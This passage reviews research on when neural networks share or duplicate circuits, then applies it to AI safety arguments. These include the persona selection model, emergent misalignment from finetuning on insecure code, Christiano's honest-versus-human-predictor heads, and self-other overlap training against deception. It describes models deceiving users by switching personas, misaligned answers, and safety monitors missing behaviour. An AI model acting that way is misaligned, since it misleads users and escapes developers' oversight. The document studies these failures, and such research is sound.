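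## Training conditions that favour sharing or duplication

Real languages differ in grammar and script, and outsiders rarely know what text a large model was trained on in each. Researchers can avoid both problems by giving every English token a new number, which creates a second language with the same grammar and meanings but no tokens in common with English. Both languages need exactly the same computation, so if a network learns it twice, the reason must lie in its training or architecture.

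### Spare capacity

In *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, Dufter and Schütze (2020) trained BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words, on an easy-to-read New Testament of 228,000 words and on a copy made by adding 2,048 to every token's number. They then checked whether the model's vector for each word was closest to the vector for its copy, and did the same for sentences. They averaged these results over two layers to get a score from 0 to 1.

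The small model used vectors of 64 numbers, and the large model's vectors were 12 times as long. The researchers expected the small model to treat the languages alike because it had no room to learn both separately. They also tried to keep the languages apart by giving each its own position embeddings (vectors that mark a token's place in the sentence) and its own special tokens, and by no longer replacing some words with random ones, which could come from either language.

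| Separation | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Position embeddings only | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| All three | 0.12 | 0.00 |

Extra capacity alone lowered the score only slightly. When the languages also had separate position embeddings, extra capacity lowered the score drastically, although the model still fitted its training text well. Extra capacity therefore seems to allow duplication rather than cause it.

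Dufter and Schütze conclude that limited capacity and all three points of contact are necessary, a stronger claim than their results support. The small model still scored 0.68 without shared special tokens or random replacements, as long as the languages shared position embeddings. The large model was also trained at a lower learning rate, so size was not the only difference.

In both models, the score rose late in training. In the large one, most of the rise came after the model had begun to overfit, so it matched up the languages even though it had the capacity to represent them separately. This resembles grokking, in which an efficient circuit slowly replaces a memorising one. Weight decay could be responsible here too, but the experiment did not vary it.

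The score measures whether the two languages have similar representations. A common circuit would need them, but separate circuits could also produce them.

### Similarity of input form

Position embeddings mattered so much in this experiment because they were one of the few things the two languages had in common. Reversing the word order of every sentence in the copy had an even larger effect, lowering the small model's score from 0.70 to 0.01. The reversed language had the same words, meanings and word pairs, and the model learned to predict it about as well. But the first word of an English sentence now matched the last word of its copy, whose position depends on sentence length, so the model had no fixed rule for converting one position into the other.

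The content of the text also mattered. When Dufter and Schütze trained each language on a different half of the New Testament, the score dropped to 0.25, even with twice as many passes through the data.

They found similar effects in real languages. They trained larger models on Wikipedia text in English, German and Hindi, then finetuned them only in English to judge how two sentences are logically related. On German sentences, these models were right 57% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. German accuracy fell to 41% when the German training text was in reverse order and to 37% with all three separations. English accuracy hardly changed.

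Deliberately mixing the languages also helped. When the researchers replaced a hidden word with a similar word from another language in 30% of cases, accuracy rose to 61% in German and from 45% to 54% in Hindi. So input form affects how well a skill transfers between real languages. This is better evidence of sharing than a similarity score, but it doesn't prove that the languages use the same weights.

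### Balance of the data

Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, found that a model shares more between two languages when it sees one more often than the other than when it sees both equally often. They trained GPT-2-style models with 85 million non-embedding parameters on 1.2 billion tokens of English books. They randomly assigned each passage to English or to an artificial copy of English, so the two languages had no tokens or passages in common.

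To measure whether training on one language helped with another, they estimated how much text a single-language model would need to predict the second language as well as the multilingual model did. Dividing this estimate by the amount of text the multilingual model had in that language gives its token efficiency. A value above 1 means the other languages helped, and a value below 1 means they interfered.

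| Languages | Division of the data | Efficiency, main language | Efficiency, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% each | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 90% and 10% | 1.00 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 10% each | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| 10 | 50% for one, 5.6% for each of the others | 1.15 | 3.56 |

When the training data was split evenly between the two languages, the model did worse than a model trained on just one language's half of the data. It had apparently learned English twice, and the two versions competed for the model's capacity. With a 90/10 split, the model did as well on the rarer language as if it had been trained on twice as much text in that language.

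The internal measurements are consistent with this. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of matching tokens was 0.02 with the even split and 0.28 with the uneven one. For gradients from matching passages, it rose from 0.07 to 0.53. With the uneven split, training on one language therefore changed the model in ways that also suited the other, and such agreement between updates favours a common circuit. However, the gradients may agree because the representations already match, so these measurements do not show which came first.

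The earlier calculation about speed suggests a reason for the effect. A network learns to connect to a finished circuit faster than it learns a new one, and with a 90/10 split the main language's circuits develop earlier, so the rarer language can reuse them. With an even split, both sets of circuits develop together, and neither is ready for the other language to reuse. Schäfer and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that imbalance had no such effect in Word2Vec, a simple model that learns a vector for each word. Word2Vec has no layers that both languages pass through, so it has no circuit for the rarer language to reuse.

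The evidence that uneven data encourages sharing is weaker for English and French. French had an efficiency of 0.82 with an even split and 1.05 when it made up 10% of the data. Using the same tokens for word pieces that occur in both languages raised the efficiency with uneven data to 1.27. But the imbalance did not make the model's representations or gradients for the two languages more similar, and the benefit disappeared with longer training. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that models of this size rely on surface patterns, which an exact copy preserves but a translation does not.

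### Number and variety of tasks

Experiments on recurrent networks provide the most detailed evidence on how one network learns many tasks. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained networks on 15 tasks from neuroscience. In one, the network receives a direction, holds it in memory during a delay and then responds in the same direction. In another, it responds in the opposite direction. All tasks share the same direction inputs and outputs, and a separate rule input indicates the task.

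Such a network tends to settle into a stable state, called a fixed point, if its inputs stay constant. It can remember any direction by having a ring of these states, one for each direction. To test whether two tasks used the same ring, the researchers changed the rule input from one task to the other in 20 steps and tracked the fixed points. For similar tasks, the ring shifted smoothly. For a pair of dissimilar tasks, the relevant fixed point jumped to a different place, which suggests separate mechanisms. However, another path between the two rule inputs might have avoided the jump.

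Ablation gave matching results. When the researchers switched off a group of neurons active during delayed responses, performance fell only on tasks with a delayed response. Training tasks together did not always lead to sharing, since a few tasks with unusual requirements had their own mechanisms.

The best evidence of reuse comes from teaching a new task to networks that have already learned others. Driscoll and colleagues froze all the connections between neurons and trained only the rule input for the new task. The networks had to remember a direction and then respond in the opposite one. Networks that already knew two tasks containing these parts learned it about as quickly as networks that knew all 14 other tasks. Networks that had never learned to respond in the opposite direction were much slower or failed.

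Reuse of an existing circuit is the better explanation for the fast learners, because they learned the new task sooner than networks without the necessary part and their activity closely matched that on the earlier tasks. The frozen connections alone do not prove reuse. They meant that the networks had to use existing weights, but some of the slower networks eventually developed a new fixed point in those same weights.

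*A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 networks that each learned five kinds of choice task. Four of the tasks produced largely overlapping patterns of activity, while the fifth, which presented the options one after another, used nearly separate directions of activity. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) also found shared patterns of activity in monkeys that switched between three related tasks.

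Training on more tasks can favour sharing even if many of the tasks are unrelated. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* studies whether a network represents a property, such as an object's colour, in the same way regardless of the object's other properties. Networks trained on many tasks reliably developed such representations, even when only a fraction of the tasks depended closely on the underlying properties. Later circuits can then read a property in one form, but different tasks need not use the same circuit to read it.

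The experiment with ten artificial languages supports the same conclusion, since training on each language improved the model's performance on the others even when the data was evenly split. Schäfer and colleagues suspect that the model lacked the capacity for ten separate versions of English. But each language also had only a fifth as much text as in the two-language experiment, so the model had more to gain from text in the others. Varying model size and the amount of text separately would show which mattered.

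### How much of the task space training covers

Whether a network shares circuits depends less on the number of training tasks than on which combinations of operations they contain. If two operations always occur together and in the same proportion, the network has no way to separate them using the training data. It could learn the pair as one unit and would then have to learn each operation again when it occurred separately.

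Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, worked out when a network can identify the modules that its tasks are built from. They generated tasks with a teacher network that combined a known set of modules in different ways, and trained a student network on examples of the teacher's behaviour. The student was a hypernetwork, which produces the weights of another network for each task. They proved that a student can identify the modules without training on a number of combinations that grows exponentially with the number of modules. For example, 20 modules that each task either uses or leaves out can be combined in over a million ways.

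The proof identifies the teacher's modules only up to a linear transformation, so each student module may be a blend of several teacher modules. In experiments that met the theory's conditions, students with limited data also learned solutions that worked for new combinations. But the student's architecture was designed to combine modules, so the result covers which modules such a network finds, not whether an ordinary network would develop any.

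*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025) found that enlarging both an ordinary network and its training data was enough for the network to handle new combinations, provided that the training tasks covered enough of the possibilities. It also proved that an ordinary network can approximate a broad class of such tasks with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. A compact solution therefore exists, although the proof does not show that training finds it.

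In the networks that succeeded, a linear classifier could identify a task's parts from the hidden activations. This would be expected if the network used those parts as units, but a network could also represent each part clearly and then process every combination with different weights.

The evidence on coverage in language models is still mostly theoretical. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) gives sufficient conditions under which training on written reasoning reveals separate skills and the routes that pass information between them. A model that does not separate them may learn a template for the whole chain of steps, tied to the kind of problem it came from.

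### Order of training

Even if a head start for one language encourages sharing, training on the languages one after the other failed when Schäfer and colleagues tried it with English and its copy. By the end, the model had almost completely lost the first language, and its efficiency on the second was only 0.47. The lower learning rate in the second half may be part of the reason, but having finished circuits for the first language was not enough to help the model learn the second.

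A partial switch worked better. The model trained on a 90/10 mixture of the two languages for the first half and a 10/90 mixture for the second, so it saw equal amounts of both overall. With 3.6 billion tokens in total, it predicted both languages better than a model trained on an even mixture throughout. An imbalance at each point in training therefore helps, even when the totals are equal. For English and French, however, no schedule improved both languages.

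Training order also affects which neurons the tasks use. When recurrent networks learn cognitive tasks one after another, penalizing changes to weights that earlier tasks need leaves two similar tasks with fewer neurons that only one of them uses. By contrast, Csordás and colleagues found little overlap when they froze the weights used by earlier image tasks and reset all the others. Slight adjustments to old weights may make them easier to reuse for a new task, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to confirm this.

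### Goals that change but keep their parts

Research on evolution offers a different reason why order might matter. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon simulated the evolution of networks through random changes and selection. One goal for the networks was to detect whether exactly one of inputs A and B was on and exactly one of inputs C and D was on. After some generations, the goal changed to the same two tests joined by "or" instead of "and", and later it changed back.

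Under a constant goal, such simulations usually produce networks without modules. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* explains that even a network that starts out modular soon gains connections that improve its performance and blur the modules. According to the same paper, when goals change but share the same subgoals, the networks develop a module for each subgoal and quickly rewire the connections between modules after each change.

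Changing goals can favour reuse over time while leaving duplicates in place. The network reuses its modules from one goal to the next, but it still has one module for A and B and another for C and D that does the same computation.

Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly, and used it to suggest why evolution can reach a solution much faster under such changing goals than under a constant goal.

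Later simulations give conflicting results about how general the effect is. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* argues that modularity can evolve without fluctuating goals. In its simulated gene networks, modules arise when a network must produce new patterns of activity while preserving old ones. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports that alternating targets did not increase modularity under any combination of settings, even when only half of the target changed.

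All of these networks evolved through mutation and selection, which favour structures that a few random changes can adapt. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once, usually on a mixture of tasks, so it may not favour adaptability in the same way.

### Initial weights and regularisation

Large initial weights kept the gated networks of Saxe and colleagues in the lazy regime and prevented sharing. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, note that widening a network usually pushes it towards the same regime. An experiment that changes only the width may therefore change how the network learns as well as its capacity.

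To separate these effects, Huang and Rajan scaled the outputs so that features changed to the same extent at every width. Across 3,400 recurrent networks, wider networks then reached more similar solutions from different random starts. So did networks with penalties that encouraged sparse or low-rank weights. These results come from comparing separately trained networks, which could agree closely even if they all contained the same duplicate circuits.

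*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) includes an example of duplication in a network that was modular by design. The network had two inputs, each with its own block of neurons, and a later layer that combined their outputs. The researchers trained it with weight decay on functions of the form

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = χ[ψ₁(*x*₁) + ψ₂(*x*₂)].

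When the modular network was trained on a bell-shaped function, each block learned to compute a quadratic function of its input, as the target required. The modular design helped the network generalise far beyond its training data, but the network learned squaring separately for each input.

In Driscoll and colleagues' multitask networks, common mechanisms appeared in every design tested, including those with different initial weights and activation functions. The activation function affected how easy the mechanisms were to find. Each mechanism tended to occupy its own group of neurons when activations could only be positive. When activations could also be negative, the same mechanisms were spread across many neurons, so a search for groups of specialised neurons would have missed them.

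### Recurrence, gating and experts

The cognitive tasks shared inputs and outputs, which is a more likely explanation for the results of Driscoll and colleagues than recurrence. Recurrence alone cannot explain them, because the LSTMs that learned two separate sums were also recurrent. In those LSTMs, each sum had its own inputs and outputs. The tasks' common form also mattered in the looped transformers.

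In the cognitive tasks, the rule input also acted as a form of gating by steering the network's activity towards the mechanisms each task needed. A language model has to learn to get this signal from the prompt.

Dividing a model into experts could help or hinder sharing. If the model sends months and plain numbers to the same experts, one addition circuit can handle both, but if it sends them to different experts, each kind of input needs its own. *On the specialization of neural modules* argues that a modular architecture does not guarantee that its modules will specialise in useful parts of a task. Its evidence is a theory of simple linear modules and experiments on more complex networks. Neither the theory nor the experiments establish whether the experts in a large language model duplicate one another's circuits.

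### Why the evidence on size conflicts

Larger language models do not necessarily have more spare capacity, because they usually train on more text and more tasks. For example, Dufter and Schütze's large BERT and Schäfer and colleagues' standard model both have about 85 million parameters, excluding embeddings. That is enormous for the 228,000-word text and its copy used by Dufter and Schütze, but not for the 1.2 billion tokens used by Schäfer and colleagues. This partly explains why Anthropic found more features common to several languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, even though spare capacity should make sharing less necessary.

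Sharing does not require limited capacity. Driscoll and colleagues trained recurrent networks nearly ten times as large as their usual ones and removed the noise that might have used up capacity. To their surprise, the networks still used the same fixed points for different tasks. They suspect that this reflects the structure of the tasks, possibly helped by a bias of gradient descent. Their standard training also penalised large weights and activations, which could favour sharing in networks of any size.

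Schäfer and colleagues compared models with 11, 85 and 303 million parameters. When the training data was split 90/10 between two languages, the rarer language benefited more in the smallest and largest models than in the middle one. One possible reason is that the smallest model had too little capacity to handle the languages separately, while the largest was better at finding patterns common to both. They measured only performance and did not test either explanation by looking for shared circuits.

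The effect of model size also depended on the balance of the data. In the largest model, a 90/10 split gave better results in both artificial languages than an even split. For English and French, a larger model also increased the benefit to the rarer language, but less strongly. If this continues at larger scales, the uneven mixtures used to train many language models could help explain why bigger models seem to share more across languages. Anthropic's comparison did not vary the balance of the data, so it cannot test this explanation.

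### The conditions compared

The table lists the direction of each effect and the kind of system in which researchers observed it.

| Condition | Effect on sharing | Best evidence | Systems studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | Allows duplication if inputs are also separate, but does not prevent sharing | Dufter and Schütze; Driscoll and colleagues | Small BERT models; recurrent networks |
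| Many tasks with common parts | Increases it | Driscoll and colleagues | Recurrent networks |
| Wide coverage of combinations | Helps networks find reusable parts | Schug and colleagues | Hypernetworks on artificial tasks |
| Similar input form | Increases it | Dufter and Schütze | BERT models on artificial and real languages |
| Uneven data | Increases it for artificial copies; no clear effect for real languages | Schäfer and colleagues | GPT-2-type models |
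| Training in sequence | Causes forgetting if the switch is complete; a partial switch can help | Schäfer and colleagues | GPT-2-type models on artificial languages |
| Changing goals with common parts | Often produces reusable modules, but may leave duplicates | Kashtan and Alon | Simulated evolution |
| Large initial weights | Reduce it | Saxe and colleagues | Gated linear networks |
| Weight decay | Increases it if tasks have the same inputs | Shenouda and colleagues | Small ReLU networks |
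| Same weights at several steps | Increases it if intermediate results resemble ordinary inputs | Zhang and colleagues | Looped transformers |
| Experts | Depends on which tokens go to which experts | *On the specialization of neural modules* | Mainly linear modules |

Networks share circuits most reliably when tasks need the same computation and their inputs and outputs have a common form. These conditions produced sharing in every design that Driscoll and colleagues tried. Evidence from models trained on real languages also supports the importance of input form, although it comes from transfer between languages rather than from intervening on a circuit.

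The evidence that initial weights, changing goals and coverage of combinations affect sharing comes from toy networks or simulations. Uneven data has clearly affected internal representations only when one language was an exact copy of the other. To get a large language model to use one circuit for two tasks, an engineer could reasonably start by making the tasks' inputs more alike, but would still have to test the finished model to see whether this had worked.

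## Safety arguments that predict behaviour from shared machinery

Several arguments about AI safety predict a model's behaviour in untested situations by assuming that it uses the same machinery there as in the situations researchers have studied. If the model instead uses a duplicate or some other mechanism, the prediction can fail without warning.

The arguments differ in how much machinery the model must share across tasks for them to hold. Some require only shared features, such as one direction that represents deceit both in a fictional villain and in the model's own replies. Others require a shared computation, such as two answering circuits that use the same model of how people think. The most demanding arguments require a shared decision process, in which the same circuits weigh the options and choose an action regardless of who is affected. Evidence of shared features is much easier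 to find, but it does not establish that a model shares computations or decision processes.

### The Assistant as one character among many

In post-training, developers train a pretrained language model on dialogues until it answers as a helpful assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches the model to simulate many characters, or personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant.

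If this is right, developers can predict the effect of training by asking what sort of person would give the answers in the training examples. They can also use text about people to look for dangerous traits in the model, because it should represent deceit in the Assistant much as it does in other characters. Both methods require the model to use the same features for the Assistant as for other characters. Predicting everything an AI assistant does would also require its decisions to come only from the circuits that simulate characters.

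Marks and colleagues cite several experiments as evidence of shared features. Sparse autoencoders trained on a pretrained model usually still work on the post-trained version. Templeton and colleagues found features that are active on text in which people are sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic, and injecting these features made the Assistant behave that way. Lu and colleagues found a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. It also exists in the pretrained versions of the models, where it seems to represent people who resemble the Assistant.

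Some of these experiments intervene on the features, which makes them stronger evidence than overlap alone. They show that one direction has matching effects on different characters, but not that the same circuits turn that direction into behaviour. The evidence on the traits that van der Weij and co-authors study in reinforcement learning has the same limitation.

The evidence may also overstate reuse. Marks and colleagues warn that features from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features learned later, so researchers would mostly find the reused ones. In one study they cite, under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. But this count doesn't measure the features' influence, and features specific to post-trained models often concern behaviour that matters for safety, such as refusing requests.

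### What could exist beside the personas

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about how much of an AI assistant's behaviour personas explain, and do not claim that personas explain all of it. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, the model has its own goals and plays the Assistant only when that serves them. In between, a simple mechanism called the router chooses which persona to simulate and may pursue a goal that no persona has.

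They give three reasons to expect that post-training mostly reuses personas. Pretraining has already taught the model to simulate people pursuing many goals in many circumstances. Post-training consists almost entirely of dialogues in which a plausible person could give the desired answers. And deep learning probably tends to adapt existing mechanisms, as evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

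The last reason is an analogy and needs support from training experiments. Those described so far suggest that conditions favour reuse, because the persona circuits exist before post-training and dialogues resemble text the model has already seen. This largely meets the premise about access, one of the four premises in the case for a single copy. But Csordás and colleagues found little reuse of image circuits that the network had already learned, so these conditions don't guarantee reuse.

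Even if a model reuses its personas completely, it could still deceive users by switching between them. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge extends to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, it misleads the user even though neither character is lying, so a search for features of lying could find nothing.

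Experiments with coin flips show that post-training also affects how a model continues the user's text, not just the Assistant's replies. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 text in which a user offers it one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip, and had it continue the user's text. In one example, heads meant a task the model prefers and tails meant a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, it gave the preferred outcome a substantially higher probability, while the pretrained model usually stayed near 50%.

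One explanation is that the Assistant's traits leak into other characters. Another is that the model itself has acquired preferences. Marks and colleagues do not think the evidence shows which is right. They expect that much larger post-training runs would create more opportunities for goals outside any persona. However, post-training grew substantially in 2025, and they did not notice the persona account's predictions getting worse.

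If a model learned a separate decision process for, say, long programming tasks, its character in conversation would be a poor guide to its behaviour in those tasks. Developers could improve the Assistant's character without changing that process.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Some of the best evidence that models share features between characters comes from training that had unwanted effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues finetuned models on 6,000 programming examples whose answers contained security flaws. The models then sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes in response to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the rate of misaligned answers in the original study was 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely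 disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

Training models to stop refusing requests in a narrow area can have the same effect, as Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues found in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect in three model families and in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. A single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause it. Because such an adapter reads only one direction and writes another, it more plausibly activates features the model already has than builds a malicious character from nothing.

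Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, identified candidates for these features in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model before and after finetuning on incorrect advice. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had grown most and tested what happened when they added each to the original model. Ten had especially strong effects.

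The strongest feature, called the toxic persona feature, is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the finetuned models. Its activity rose even when only 5% of the training examples were bad, a level at which the models showed no misalignment on the standard questions.

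In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Adding a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering in the other direction returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for text connected to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

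These features affect different kinds of bad behaviour. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire could increase factual errors. A model may therefore reuse several traits across subjects and combine them differently after each kind of training.

### Is the shared route necessary?

Nadaf used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to test whether finetuning depends on features a model already has. The model read the same answer after two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected who the speaker was supposed to be. Nadaf used these differences to find four directions in each of four subject areas. On a scale from 0 to 1, the directions from different areas overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with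 less than 0.001 for random directions.

Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout finetuning on bad advice. The rate of misaligned answers was 0%, compared with 27.7% after normal finetuning and 27.5% when Nadaf removed random directions instead. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers in up to 45.4% of cases.

These results suggest that broad misalignment cannot develop without the shared directions, but the model also failed to learn the bad advice in its training data. Removing these directions may have kept the model from acting as a reckless adviser on any subject, rather than just keeping bad advice on one subject from spreading to others.

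Removing the shared directions after normal finetuning eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. The rest may come from other mechanisms, or this intervention may be too weak. If other mechanisms are responsible, a safety monitor that tracks only the shared directions could miss behaviour that no longer depends on them.

### Why the broad solution might be easier to learn

A model trained on bad financial advice could learn to be reckless only about finance, or to be reckless in general. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Soligo and colleagues which found that the general solution is much easier to reach, judged by its efficiency and stability. We would expect this if the model uses the same features for character across many subjects. Changing those features would then be enough to fit the data, while the narrow solution would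 also need a mechanism to confine the change to finance.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues tried 29 learning-rate schedules for finetuning one model on one dataset of risky financial advice, looking for less harmful solutions. No schedule combined a similar or lower training error with better behaviour on other subjects. However, the training did not encourage good behaviour outside finance. The results show that changing the schedule is a poor way to find a solution that confines the harmful behaviour to finance, but they do not show that such solutions are rare.

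Training data that penalises the broad solution can limit misalignment to prompts that resemble the harmful examples. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

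The researchers found the same pattern when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned if an instruction asked for a programming format. Without that instruction, the rate stayed below 0.4%, even with 90% insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn conditional personas, which appear only in certain contexts. So a model can share features for character across subjects and still learn when to use them.

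Further training that appears to cure a misaligned model may only confine the harmful persona to certain contexts without removing it. Wang and colleagues finetuned their misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. But Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code could still give misaligned answers to prompts with programming cues after training on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation.

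Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found another problem with such cures. In their first experiments, about 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to realign a model, which then resisted further training on bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and a realigned model could become misaligned again. The weight changes that earlier work had linked to misalignment also did not consistently track the model's behaviour.

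*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of emergent misalignment's broad effect as contested and cites evidence that measured rates change substantially with the judge and the threshold. In Nadaf's own runs, insecure code produced 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers and the educational version 4.5 to 8.0%, which reverses the original order. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a different explanation, that finetuning damages the model's ability to keep personas apart. It proposes training on harmful data while preserving that ability, to see whether the Assistant still becomes harmful.

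If shared features do produce the effect, reuse alone is not reassuring. A model with separate features for its character as a programmer and as an adviser could have learned to write insecure code without recommending crimes. But separate features would also limit the benefits of good training, because teaching the model to be honest about code would not make its advice more honest.

### Honest answers and predicted human answers

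The next argument concerns a model that learns to answer questions by training on people's answers. It could learn to report what its internal model of the world implies or to predict what a person would say. Both methods fit the training examples if the people were right. They give different answers when people are mistaken or don't know the answer, which is when an honest answer would be most useful.

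In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to make training favour the honest method, and Evan Hubinger, also an alignment researcher, worked through the proposal in more detail. The argument assumes that training favours less complex models, meaning those that take fewer bits to specify.

Predicting human answers initially requires less extra machinery than answering honestly, because a good model of the world already includes a model of people. The network needs only a simple way to look up what a person would say. To answer honestly, it also has to translate between human language and the concepts in its world model. The proposal tries to offset this extra machinery by also using the translation to learn about people.

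The argument treats the weights as if they were chosen in two stages. The first stage chooses some of them with the usual preference for simplicity. The second chooses the rest so that two answering circuits, called heads, give the same answers. In the intended outcome, the first stage specifies one head that answers honestly, another that predicts human answers, and a test of whether a person understands the situation. The second stage fills in the model of the person. The heads have to agree whenever the person understands, which rules out many wrong models of people, so specifying the right one takes fewer bits.

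Let *W* be the model of the world without people, *H* the model of people, *f*₋ the head that predicts human answers, *f*₊ the honest head, and *U* the test of understanding. If *C* is the cost in bits and *S* is the number of bits saved by the condition, the two networks cost:

predicting human answers: *C*(*W*) + *C*(*f*₋) + *C*(*H*)

answering honestly: *C*(*W*) + *C*(*f*₋) + *C*(*f*₊) + *C*(*U*) + *C*(*H*) − *S*

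The honest network is simpler only if *S* is greater than *C*(*f*₊) + *C*(*U*). For example, if the honest head takes 10 bits and the test takes 15, the condition has to save more than 25 bits.

The reduction in complexity depends on a shared computation, not just on similar features. In a discussion of the proposal, Hubinger said that none of his complexity arguments would work if the heads were separate models that could not reuse weights. If the network had one model of people for answering questions and another for predicting events, making the heads agree would help specify the first, but the network would still need to learn the second without any such reduction.

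A preference for networks with short descriptions does not rule out a duplicate circuit, because describing the second copy as a repeat of the first adds little to the description's length. Gradient descent still has to learn the copy's weights, however, so a network with a short description may differ from the one that training finds.

### Objections to the complexity argument

One objection is that requiring the heads to agree amounts to choosing the same function twice. If the chance of choosing a particular function once is 1 in 100, the chance of choosing it for both heads is 1 in 10,000. Requiring agreement would then strengthen the existing preference for simple functions and give honesty no advantage. Hubinger accepted that this happens if the first stage fixes the weights the heads share and the second fills in the heads. In the intended outcome, the first stage fixes the heads and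 the second sets part of the shared weights.

Another concern is that forced agreement would limit the model to what people know. For example, if a user does not know German, the model might have to say that it cannot translate a German phrase. Hubinger answered that the heads need to agree only when the person understands the situation. To identify those cases, one version of the proposal uses the test, and another uses a set of questions that people reliably answer correctly.

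The first stage can also satisfy the condition easily without honesty, by specifying two heads that both predict human answers and therefore always agree. This network needs neither the translation nor the test, but it gets no saving, because the condition then provides no information about people. Hubinger regarded it as the competitor that the honest network has to beat.

The argument therefore depends on the size of the saving, *S*, which the discussion left open. A person's correct answers might reveal a lot about how that person thinks, or they might mostly repeat facts already in the world model. Until someone estimates *S*, shared weights give little reason to expect the honest solution, though they make it possible.

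### Training a model to treat itself and others alike

Self-other overlap requires more extensive sharing than any of the other proposals. Its proponents hope that a model will deceive others less if it represents them in the same way as itself. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, took the idea from neuroscience, where studies have linked empathy to overlapping brain activity for one's own experiences and other people's.

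The researchers gave language models a story in which the model and a burglar named Bob both want to steal an expensive object. Bob asks which room the object is in, and the researchers counted the answer as deceptive if the model recommended the room with a cheap object. The training prompts came in pairs that differed in who wanted the object, such as "You intend to steal" it and "Bob intends to steal" it, and the model had to suggest a room to itself or to Bob. Training reduced the average squared difference between the activations for the two prompts in one attention layer.

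The table shows the percentage of deceptive answers. The treasure hunt and escape room were new stories in which the models could also mislead Bob. Before training, the models deceived him in nearly every case.

| Model | Burglar story, before | Burglar story, after | Treasure hunt, after | Escape room, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6 | 17.3 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 9.4 | 0 | 6.6 |
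| CalmeRys-78B | 100 | 2.7 | 0 | 0.5 |

Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. In the two larger models, the training also reduced deception in both new stories, but it slightly lowered scores on a general test of ability. In Mistral, the training hardly affected deception in the treasure hunt. The smaller model may have used different machinery there, or the training may have taught it something specific to the burglar story.

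The model may have learned to name the expensive object's room no matter who asks, which would explain the results more simply than a shared decision process. When the model suggests a room to itself, it should pick the one with the expensive object, and the training makes its activations when answering Bob more like its activations in that case. A useful control would have Bob ask for the cheap object. An honest model would name the cheap object's room, while a model that had only learned to treat Bob like itself might still name the expensive object's room.

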